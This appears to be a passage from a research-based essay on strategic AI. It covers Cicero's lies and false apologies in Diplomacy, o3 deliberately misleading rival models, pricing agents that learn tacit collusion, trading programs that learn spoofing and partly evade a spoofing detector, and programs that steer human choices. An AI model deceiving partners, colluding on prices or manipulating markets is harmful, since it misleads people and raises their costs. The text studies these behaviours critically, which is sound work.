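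Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case was premeditated, because Cicero had agreed on the attack with Germany before it reassured England. They are right that a change of mind can't explain it. But the intent is a set of moves, so it could not represent a promise to defend someone if a third party invades, and the filter had little to check. The message may simply have been what a person in France's position would write. The girlfriend excuse probably has a similar explanation, since a reason for being away doesn't contradict any military plan.

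This doesn't rule out deception by Cicero, because Park and colleagues' definition, like the functional account, doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Cicero also selected messages for their effects. Its last filter estimated how each candidate message would change the other players' moves and discarded the messages that would hurt Cicero.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, on how that filter behaved. When Cicero was about to betray someone, the language model produced honest messages about the betrayal, the filter rejected them all, and Cicero went silent. If it still needed the other player afterward, it would often open the next round with an apology, saying it hadn't seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who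 often say such things after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them twice. Nobody designed this tactic. It emerged because one rule blocked announcements of false plans and another blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's position, but neither covered false statements about the past.

So Lewis's claim is wrong, unless what Cicero did in these cases doesn't count as intentional. A collection of bad cases can't show whether Cicero was "largely honest", because that depends on how often it was honest.

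Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often deception occurred in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them there was a bot. Before each round of talks, players entered the moves they intended to make. They also marked every message they sent or received as true or as a lie. Software extracted the promised moves from the messages and compared them with the actual orders.

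The software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive. But Cicero sent almost twice as many messages per seat, so their figures come to about 1.3 flagged broken commitments per seat per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so neither comparison is precise. Cicero was probably about as reliable as an ordinary Diplomacy player.

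Human players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero, but in only 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence of how often Cicero lied, because they recognized just five of the 45 lies that people told one another. They also told 273 of their 318 deliberate lies to Cicero.

### Planning or persuasion?

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. The number of centers is better evidence of its skill. On average, Cicero finished with more centers than people did in all seven starting positions. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

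To find out whether Cicero achieved this by talking, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player made a suggested move they had not originally planned. Cicero and the human players each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people, while Cicero succeeded with people only 10.9% of the time. Cicero was also hard to persuade. People succeeded in 8.6% of their attempts, and other copies of Cicero in 7.0%.

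Another experiment had no human players. In each of 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three of them could send messages. Those three used full English in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The best kind of communication gained 0.2 more centers than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while starting as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

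Jonathan May, one of the researchers, concludes in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make", but that it struggles to be convincing.

I would expect most of this conclusion to hold up, but the evidence for it has gaps.

The players knew that a bot was present and became good at spotting it, so they may have ignored suggestions because they came from a bot. In the anonymous league, the same messages might have persuaded more people. The games among copies of Cicero are weak evidence about human opponents, because Cicero barely reacts to what others tell it. The measure of persuasion also leaves out useful messages that don't suggest a move, such as a false apology that keeps an ally from retaliating. A better test would be to have a silent Cicero play against people who can talk, which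 Wongkamjan and colleagues did not do.

Talk does seem to matter when people play one another. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as reasoning, compliments and apologies. All eight had weak positive correlations with gaining supply centers, the highest being 0.24 for discussing concrete moves and 0.20 for building rapport. Doing well may also cause some of the talk, since a player who is doing well has more to offer and more people to talk to.

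A program can also win someone's trust without language. Meta also built Diplodocus, a program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. In a game that Zijlstra describes to Dharna and colleagues, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into Austria, which Zijlstra controlled. It then repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason, which looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked.

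### Chatbots without Diplomacy training

Since 2025, researchers have also tested general-purpose language models not trained for Diplomacy. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, launched in June 2025, set 18 of them against one another, seven at a time. OpenAI's o3 schemed, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. Firstpost reports that o3 won most of the 15 games. In its private diary, o3 recorded that it had deliberately misled the model playing Germany. It also drew Claude out of an alliance with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. The diary is closer to evidence of intent than anything in Cicero's records, although a model that has read about Diplomacy might also write such entries to imitate how schemers in the game are expected to behave.

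Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, ran a more systematic test. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. o3 scored highest, at 41.2 on a scale that combines survival, supply centers and speed of victory, just ahead of Kimi-K2 at 40.6. The lowest score was 29.4. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, an error that Cicero's planner largely avoids by choosing among legal moves.

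For four models, Duffy and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify promises and check whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with large differences between kinds of promise:

| Model | To support a unit | To attack together | Not to attack | To stay out of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
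| Kimi-K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 25.3% |

Incompetence explains these rates at least as well as Duffy and colleagues' suggestion that the models may understand which promises it would hurt them to keep. A model can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a correct order of the type these models most often got wrong, and failing to act counted as breaking the promise. The rates also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

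In a separate test, models playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The test only measured how one small model responds to persuasion, and people may respond quite differently.

As with Cicero, skill at talking did not always go with skill at the board. o3 kept unusually good relations with its neighbors, but its lead over Kimi-K2 was larger in games *without* messages (3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 with them). Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Instructions also had a large effect. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the ordinary prompt and nine of ten when the prompt required constant attack.

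*Richelieu* (2024) provides the closest comparison with Cicero. It describes an agent built around a general language model, with no human game records. With GPT-4, the agent's win rate was 1.5% below Cicero's at first and about 0.7% above it after the agent had practiced against itself. For the version of Diplomacy without messages, *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model trained on only 100 games outperformed DipNet, a specialized program trained on the same games. General language models can evidently learn Diplomacy from much less human play than Cicero needed. But they played against other programs in these tests, so Cicero's results against people remain the stronger evidence about negotiating with humans.

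## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Unlike Cicero, which had to win its partners' cooperation in English, pricing programs send each other no messages. Yet in simulations, two of them can learn to charge almost as much as two companies that have secretly agreed to fix prices.

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites research showing that by 2015, more than a third of the vendors selling a sample of 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Older pricing software follows rules that people wrote. Newer programs can develop their own strategies through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, here profit.

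### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and tacit collusion

The simulated market has two sellers with similar products, each of which costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculate in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that this price is about 1.47 and gives each seller a profit of 0.2229 per round. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.3375 on each.

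Two separate sellers could also both charge 1.93, but each would be tempted to undercut the other. A seller that dropped to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.93 would earn about 0.41 in that round and leave the rival with 0.20. The rival would then cut its price, and both prices would gradually fall back toward 1.47.

A cartel prevents this by agreement, which is illegal. In tacit collusion, sellers make no agreement, but each keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. The retaliation needn't be severe. The cut to 1.66 gains a seller about 0.07 once, but it loses 0.11 in a single round at competitive prices afterward, so a seller that takes the next round into account does better not to cut. Antitrust law generally targets explicit agreements and is fairly lenient toward tacit collusion, partly because tacit collusion is thought to be very difficult for people.

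### A table of 3,375 numbers

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a program that uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program chooses among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. It receives the prices both sellers charged in the previous round and the profit it has just made. It has no information about demand, and it treats its rival's price as part of the environment.

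With 15 possible prices for each seller, there are 225 possible situations, and in each of them the program can charge 15 prices. It therefore keeps a table of 3,375 numbers. The entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) estimates the total profit, now and in the future, from charging price *p* in situation *s*. After each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

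Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest entry for that situation. The discount factor *δ*, set at 0.95, makes profit in each round count 5% less than profit in the round before. The learning rate *α* determines how far one round moves the entry. Suppose *α* is 0.15, the old entry is 5, the profit is 0.32 and the highest entry for the new situation is 6. The new entry is then 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.15.

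This rule can account for retaliation even though it doesn't refer to a competitor. If cutting the price tends to lead to situations in which profits are low because the rival's price is also low, those situations will have low entries, and the entry for cutting the price will fall too.

The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks one at random in case another price is better. These random choices become rarer over time. In the experiment's main setting, they fall from 67% of choices after 100,000 rounds to 2% after a million.

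### What the programs learned

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues use a profit-gain index:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure of profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. If the competitive profit is 0.2229 per round and the monopoly profit is 0.3375, a profit of 0.32 gives (0.32 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.85.

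This was also the average result across 1,000 simulated markets in the main setting. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and Δ was between 70% and 90% for all of them. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program that hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable would also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' pricing had settled, forced one program to cut its price for one round, and then let both continue as they had learned to. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, however large the forced cut had been. The program that had made the cut also priced low in that round, as if anticipating that response. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to their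 original prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% in this example, and such cuts were unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

Another check was to make collusion impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a rival for cutting its price, made only modest extra profits. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs short-sighted by lowering *δ* to 0.35, Δ fell to 16%, barely above the 12% that the coarse list of prices alone could produce.

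### Strategy or failure to learn

The most obvious objection is that the learning takes far too long. With middling settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years for one that changed them daily.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before the programs settle, and that companies could train them in simulation first. But a program that has learned to collude with one partner does not collude well with a new one at first. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different markets, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Learning time matters less for trading programs, which can interact millions of times in a few days.

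Another objection is that what looks like collusion can come from imperfect exploration instead of sophistication. Abada and Lambin (2023), who studied programs that operate batteries, argue this in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), this can happen because sellers keep charging whatever prices they have reached once random experimentation ends, so they never learn what undercutting would have earned. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

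Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed what the programs learn from each round. According to den Boer and colleagues' summary, prices became competitive when the programs updated their estimates for every price they could have charged, not just the one they chose. The poker programs learn in much the same way. A real seller can only do this if it has a good idea of demand, but many sellers do.

Den Boer and colleagues also dispute the evidence from the forced price cuts, showing that strategies without punishment can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, they add that both companies must commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, from the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better. Coordinating this closely would probably require an illegal agreement. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov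 likewise found in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, agree that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, which they call "spurious" collusion. They distinguish it from "genuine" collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, and study how the rate and type of exploration affect which of the two occurs.

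*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the original experiment and provides the strongest evidence so far against genuine collusion. High prices appeared again, and a one-round price cut was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, calculated against the rival's fixed strategy, raised profits by 17.5% on average. This suggests that prices stay high because neither program ever tries the profitable deviation.

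This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which also compared each program with its best response and found an average loss of only 0.2%. The original calculation may have assumed that a seller returns to its learned strategy after deviating once, whereas the new one lets it plan a series of prices. Until someone explains the difference, it seems safest to conclude that Q-learning programs reliably reach high prices in these simulations, but that nobody has shown they do so through effective threats.

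The reason prices are high makes no difference to customers, but it affects how long the high prices will last. If they result from a mistake, a company with better software has a reason to undercut them. But better software may not always bring prices down. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller whose program has a guarantee of low regret over time, like that of the poker programs. If the other seller sets whatever prices earn the most against that program, prices can end up near the monopoly level, even though neither seller makes threats and both pursue their own profit competently.

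### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) provides the main evidence from a real market. It studies petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to its rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these shifted at about the same time. A station might also adopt the software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore used adoption across the station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt, since a decision at headquarters has little to do with conditions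 around any one station.

Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had raised profits just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors and single adopters in a pair should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

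The evidence from the stations doesn't show that their pricing programs learned to collude, as the programs in the simulations did. Nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations used, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Fairly simple rules for responding to a rival's price can also raise prices without learning.

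### Language models as price-setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested general-purpose language models in a similar simulated market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, and that Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether systems without these weaknesses would also collude.

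In one experiment, each seller was a copy of GPT-4 given the history of prices and profits and told to make money in the long run. The instructions did not mention collusion, but prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small differences in wording had a large effect. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The models' written plans also showed more concern about starting a price war when the instructions stressed long-run profit.

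This removes the objection about learning time, since the models had no training in the market. But it is weak evidence about narrow ability, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about price wars and may avoid them for the same reasons an economics student would.

Fish and colleagues' sellers also all ran on the same model. Two copies of GPT-4 may cooperate easily because, like two copies of a Hanabi program, they share the same conventions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real companies use models with different capabilities, private instructions and unequal information, any of which could make coordination harder.

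### RealPage and the new state laws

The largest legal dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases. If so, the landlords didn't need programs that could learn to collude by trial and error, because they were all taking advice from the same company, which had their competitors' data.

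A settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would require RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents. The company could still train its models on confidential data, but only if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025).

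Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in that case in October 2026. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, the court has not decided who is right, so the case provides no ruling on whether the software raised rents. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions.

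Several states have passed their own laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the laws in California, Connecticut and New Jersey, and JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* compares New York's law with California's.

| State | Market | What the law prohibits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any | Using a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | In force since 1 January 2026 |
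| New York | Rental housing | Using pricing algorithms to set rents | Signed 16 October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Rental housing | Using software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to advise on rents or vacancies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Rental housing | Certain ways of coordinating rents, including through algorithms | In force from 1 July 2027 |

Two shops that each ran their own Q-learning program on publicly visible prices would probably break none of these laws. Most of the laws cover only housing, and California's main prohibition still requires a contract or conspiracy. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which is impossible with human managers. If the 2026 replication is right, however, forcing a one-round price cut would be a poor test, because a program can look like a disciplined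 cartel member even though a cleverer deviation would defeat it.

### Whether these programs are superhuman

A review that Calvano and colleagues cite found that people in laboratory experiments often colluded tacitly when there were two sellers, rarely when there were three, and almost never when there were four or more. The programs' Δ of 56% with four sellers suggests that they collude better than people, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct comparison. In some newer experiments, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

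Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* compares people with self-learning pricing programs in the same simulated market. Markets could become more collusive when programs set the prices. With three sellers, though, this happened only if most of them used a program and the human sellers were inexperienced. The programs were therefore not reliably better at keeping prices high than the best people tested.

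Q-learning sellers can coordinate on high prices without communicating, which people find difficult, but they are not superhuman competitors. Ataraxos beat a Stratego champion who was trying to find its weaknesses, whereas a Q-learning seller does well against a copy that has learned alongside it and can lose to a fairly simple rival. The seller needs only a table of 3,375 numbers to keep prices high. Such a program is far from general intelligence, but it can make customers pay more if the competitors' programs are equally limited.

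## Trading algorithms: profit, manipulation and collusion in financial markets

A trading program has to make its profits at the expense of other traders, including professionals with their own programs. Steady profits are therefore better evidence of skill than the high prices that two identical pricing programs can reach together. Some narrow programs clearly beat people at trading, but their advantage can come from reacting faster or from predicting prices better.

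### Speed

High-frequency trading firms run programs that can react within millionths of a second. A program that is faster than its rivals can make money even if its predictions are no better than theirs. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulates a stock market in which ten traders all predict small price movements in the same way, from the orders waiting at the exchange. Their messages took between 21 and 399 millionths of a second to reach the exchange. When nobody manipulated the market, the trader nearest the exchange made about $2,000 a day, while the other nine lost about $1,650 each.

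No person can react that quickly, so trading programs are superhuman in reaction speed by any definition. But their speed is weak evidence that they understand markets better than people do.

### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund, which Jim Simons's company Renaissance Technologies launched in 1988, has the best-documented long record of prediction. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. The compound return was 63.3%. LeCompte notes in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* that this return is after trading costs, and that perfect timing of the stock market would have returned only 39.8%.

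Fees greatly reduced returns. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* puts the annual return after fees at 39.2%, compared with 10% for the stock market. Over 31 years, $100 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees, about $2.8 million after them, and about $1,900 in the stock market. Sources differ slightly, partly because they cover different periods. Of Dollars and Data gives 62% before fees and 37% after for 1988–2021, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) gives 66.1% and 39.9% for the years since the launch.

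Luck can't plausibly explain Medallion's record. Neither can the ordinary reward for bearing market risk, because the fund's returns tended to move in the opposite direction to the market.

However, nobody could have turned $100 into $398.7 million. The fund is open only to employees and apparently pays out large sums each year to keep its size constant, probably because large trades move prices against the trader, so a small advantage disappears when too much money relies on it. Renaissance's bigger funds have done less well overall, although Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) shows that the gap was small in 2016, when one of them gained 21.5% after fees and Medallion 25%. If a program that could only buy and sell tried to gather a large share of the world's wealth, it would probably reach this limit long before anyone shut the stock markets.

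Medallion's record also reflects the work of a whole company, Renaissance, rather than a program alone. Of Dollars and Data describes how Simons kept calling Elwyn Berlekamp, who was running the trading, about gold and futures until Berlekamp quit. Simons then took over and hired the mathematicians who produced the fund's best years. Renaissance's employees are sworn to secrecy, as PWL Capital (2020) points out, so outsiders can't tell how much the software discovers and how much the staff build into it. Medallion is very good evidence that talented people with narrow programs can beat other investors, but much weaker evidence that a program could do so alone.

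Research on programs that learn to trade by themselves doesn't settle whether they trade better than people. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, compared such programs with an ideal trader who knew exactly how a simulated market worked. The programs behaved much like the ideal trader but sometimes fell short of it, and the comparison included no people. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, expects programs to be better at learning from market data but people to have information from other sources. In the accompanying slides, Goldstein (2026) says that people may still have an advantage in many cases.

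### Programs that learn to manipulate

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Traders watch it for signs of demand. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, compares the order book with incoming orders, using Nasdaq data from April 2023. Orders for immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the best-priced offers to buy were for more than double the number of shares in the best-priced offers to sell as when the imbalance was reversed.

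Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misread demand. People have done this for years. Byrd reports that the US commodities regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one that settled for $920 million.

A trading program can learn to manipulate a market when its training rewards only profit. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them with random changes. Each candidate was a list of 800 decisions to buy, sell or do nothing in a market with 900 simulated traders. After 15 million simulations, the most profitable list began with heavy buying. The buying raised the price, trend-following traders pushed it up further, and the program sold to them. This was manipulation but not spoofing,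 because the purchases were real.

The manipulation disappeared when Mizuta trained the program on fixed prices, which its trades couldn't affect. Instead, the program bought while the price was low. Developers often test trading programs on past prices, which don't respond to trades either, so a program can't learn from them how to move the market.

Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once, and every candidate faced the same traders with the same random numbers. The winning list was therefore fitted to that one market and would be useless in another. The experiment shows that a search for profit can lead to manipulation, but it doesn't show how easily this happens.

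Byrd's Q-learning trader, rewarded for profit minus small transaction costs, learned a strategy it could reuse. A version that couldn't cancel orders made about $400 a day. A version that could place and cancel waiting orders made about $62,000, mostly at the expense of the ten fast traders who watched the order book. A separate detector, which Byrd had trained on a hand-written spoofing program, gave this version's behavior an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had told the program to spoof, but Byrd had already checked that spoofing was possible and profitable with the actions it had, so finding the strategy was less impressive than inventing it would have been.

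Byrd then used the detector during training, either to reduce the reward for suspicious profits or to make suspicious actions less likely. The score fell to 0.07 and the profit to about $20,000 with the first method, and to 0.04 and about $22,000 with the second.

Byrd concludes that these versions remained profitable without learning to spoof, but the figures leave some doubt. These versions still made about 50 times as much as the trader that couldn't cancel orders. Most of the fast traders still lost about $85,000 a day each, compared with less than $1,800 against that trader. The programs were evidently still misleading the fast traders, or at least exploiting them very effectively. Byrd treats whatever the detector flags as spoofing, and acknowledges that this method can only discourage behavior the detector can flag. The programs may have learned a milder form of spoofing that it missed.

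Cartea and colleagues calculate the best strategy for a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Their result therefore doesn't depend on how one program was trained. The reward is wealth minus a penalty for holding a large position. No single action in their model is spoofing, but the best strategy sometimes combines ordinary actions to spoof. In those cases, any algorithm that learns the best strategy will spoof, so better training wouldn't remove the problem.

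A large enough penalty would remove the incentive to spoof, because an order meant for cancellation might be filled first and leave the trader with unwanted shares. Spoofing also stops being worthwhile as the gap between buying and selling prices approaches zero. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, Cartea and colleagues found some range of penalties at which spoofing was the best strategy. That result assumes that a large order always changes the balance of the order book. When they relaxed this assumption, the result held for some stocks even if large orders often failed to change the balance, but for Cisco and Intel the orders had to change it nearly every time.

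### Two ways to collude

Programs that trade on the same information can also make more money by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study this in a market with a few informed speculators, "noise" traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders but not who placed them.

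Suppose an asset has an expected value of $100, but two speculators know that it is worth $112. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, the best each can do is buy 4 units. The price rises to $108, and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. If they formed a cartel, each would buy 3 units at $106 and make $18. But each would be tempted to cheat. A speculator who bought 4.5 units while the other bought 3 would make $20.25 and leave the other with $13.50.

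The example also shows why collusion makes prices less accurate. Competition brings the price within $4 of the true value, and the cartel leaves it $6 away.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with two Q-learning programs that couldn't communicate. The programs earned collusive profits across a wide range of conditions, for two different reasons.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. They couldn't see each other's orders, but they could compare the last price with the asset's true value. An unusually large price move suggested somebody had traded aggressively, and both programs then did the same for a round or two. Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the price. A tiny disturbance had no effect, while larger ones of very different sizes all set off a similar response.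 On the profit-gain index from the pricing experiments, the programs reached about 0.75, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level. When the programs no longer stored the last price, the index fell to zero.

With a lot of random trading by "noise traders", or few investors who ignored the news, the programs shared a learning error instead. Suppose a program buys aggressively just as the noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and it stops trading aggressively. If the noise traders happen to sell, the program makes a large profit, repeats the trade and soon corrects its inflated estimate of how profitable the trade is. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Both programs become too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution. When Dou and colleagues forced one to trade more aggressively for a round, it made more money and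 the other didn't react.

They call the punishment route "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Collusion was strongest when random trading was very low or very high. Both routes made prices less accurate and made it harder to trade without moving the price.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. The objection seems right about the learning error, since two traders who are merely timid do not form a cartel. It is less convincing about the punishment route, where the programs needed memory of past prices to earn the extra profit. Even there, Dou and colleagues tested only whether small changes of strategy would be profitable. A larger or longer deviation might still defeat the programs,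 as it did in the 2026 replication of the pricing experiment.

It is also unclear how much of this would happen in a real market. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to learn, although, like pricing programs, they could learn in simulation first. Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. But a real market may differ from the experimental one even if the program behaves the same. In the $112 example, a third trader with the same information could buy the units the cartel had left unbought, and Dou and colleagues find that collusion weakens as the number of speculators grows.

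In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three researchers gave programs the ability to plan ahead. When many other traders followed trends, the programs learned to inflate a price together and then sell, again without communicating. Mizuta's program did much the same alone, but here each program also had to keep to the plan when it could have profited by selling early.

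### Language models with real money

General-purpose language models have a much shorter record as traders. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the startup Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max came first and DeepSeek's model also made a profit, but the other four lost money. The contest lasted about two weeks in a volatile market, and borrowed money magnified every gain and loss, so the results can't show whether the winner was skilled or lucky.

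In simulated markets, language models also make some of the same mistakes as human investors. They tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, and they expect recent price movements to continue. Changing their instructions can strengthen or weaken these habits. These findings don't suggest that language models trade better than professionals, and Medallion's record is still far stronger than any general model's.

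### Whose intent?

Byrd explains that under US commodity law, an order counts as spoofing if the trader places it intending to cancel it before it is filled. The regulator has added that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. A person can hardly spoof by accident under this definition, but Byrd suggests that the owner of a learning program might do so without breaking the law. Mizuta cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Gregory Scopino and worries that nobody would be responsible for the manipulation.

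Cartea and colleagues point out another gap. In their model, some misleading orders are profitable even if another trader accepts them, so the spoofer may not intend to cancel them. The researchers consider such orders illegal under the EU's market abuse regulation and US stock-trading law, though they find the American case law unclear.

Mizuta would make developers responsible for preventing manipulation, and Byrd suggests that regulators could require manipulation detectors in training. The EU already requires firms to test trading algorithms for unintended behavior. Testing could also make intent easier to establish. If a firm sees its program spoof a simulated market and uses it anyway, the firm can't easily claim that later spoofing was an accident. But the simulated market would need to respond to the program's trades, because the manipulation wouldn't show up in a test against recorded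 prices.

Collusion is harder to catch when programs can collude without communication or shared intent, and Goldstein argues that antitrust enforcement may have to change to address it. A firm testing its own program might also find nothing wrong, because the collusion depends on how other firms' programs respond, and those firms have good reason to keep their programs secret.

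## Steering choices without argument: laboratory games and social media feeds

The spoofing programs in Byrd's simulated market misled other trading programs without using words. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used small neural networks to steer people's choices in three simple games. The networks could control only the timing of rewards, the order of symbols on a screen, or the size of repayments.

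Social media feeds don't argue either. The programs that rank posts write none of them, but they choose which ones each user sees first.

### Practicing on a simulated person

Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than volunteers can provide. Dezfouli and colleagues solved this problem in three steps:

1. They took records of people playing a game normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice from what had happened so far.
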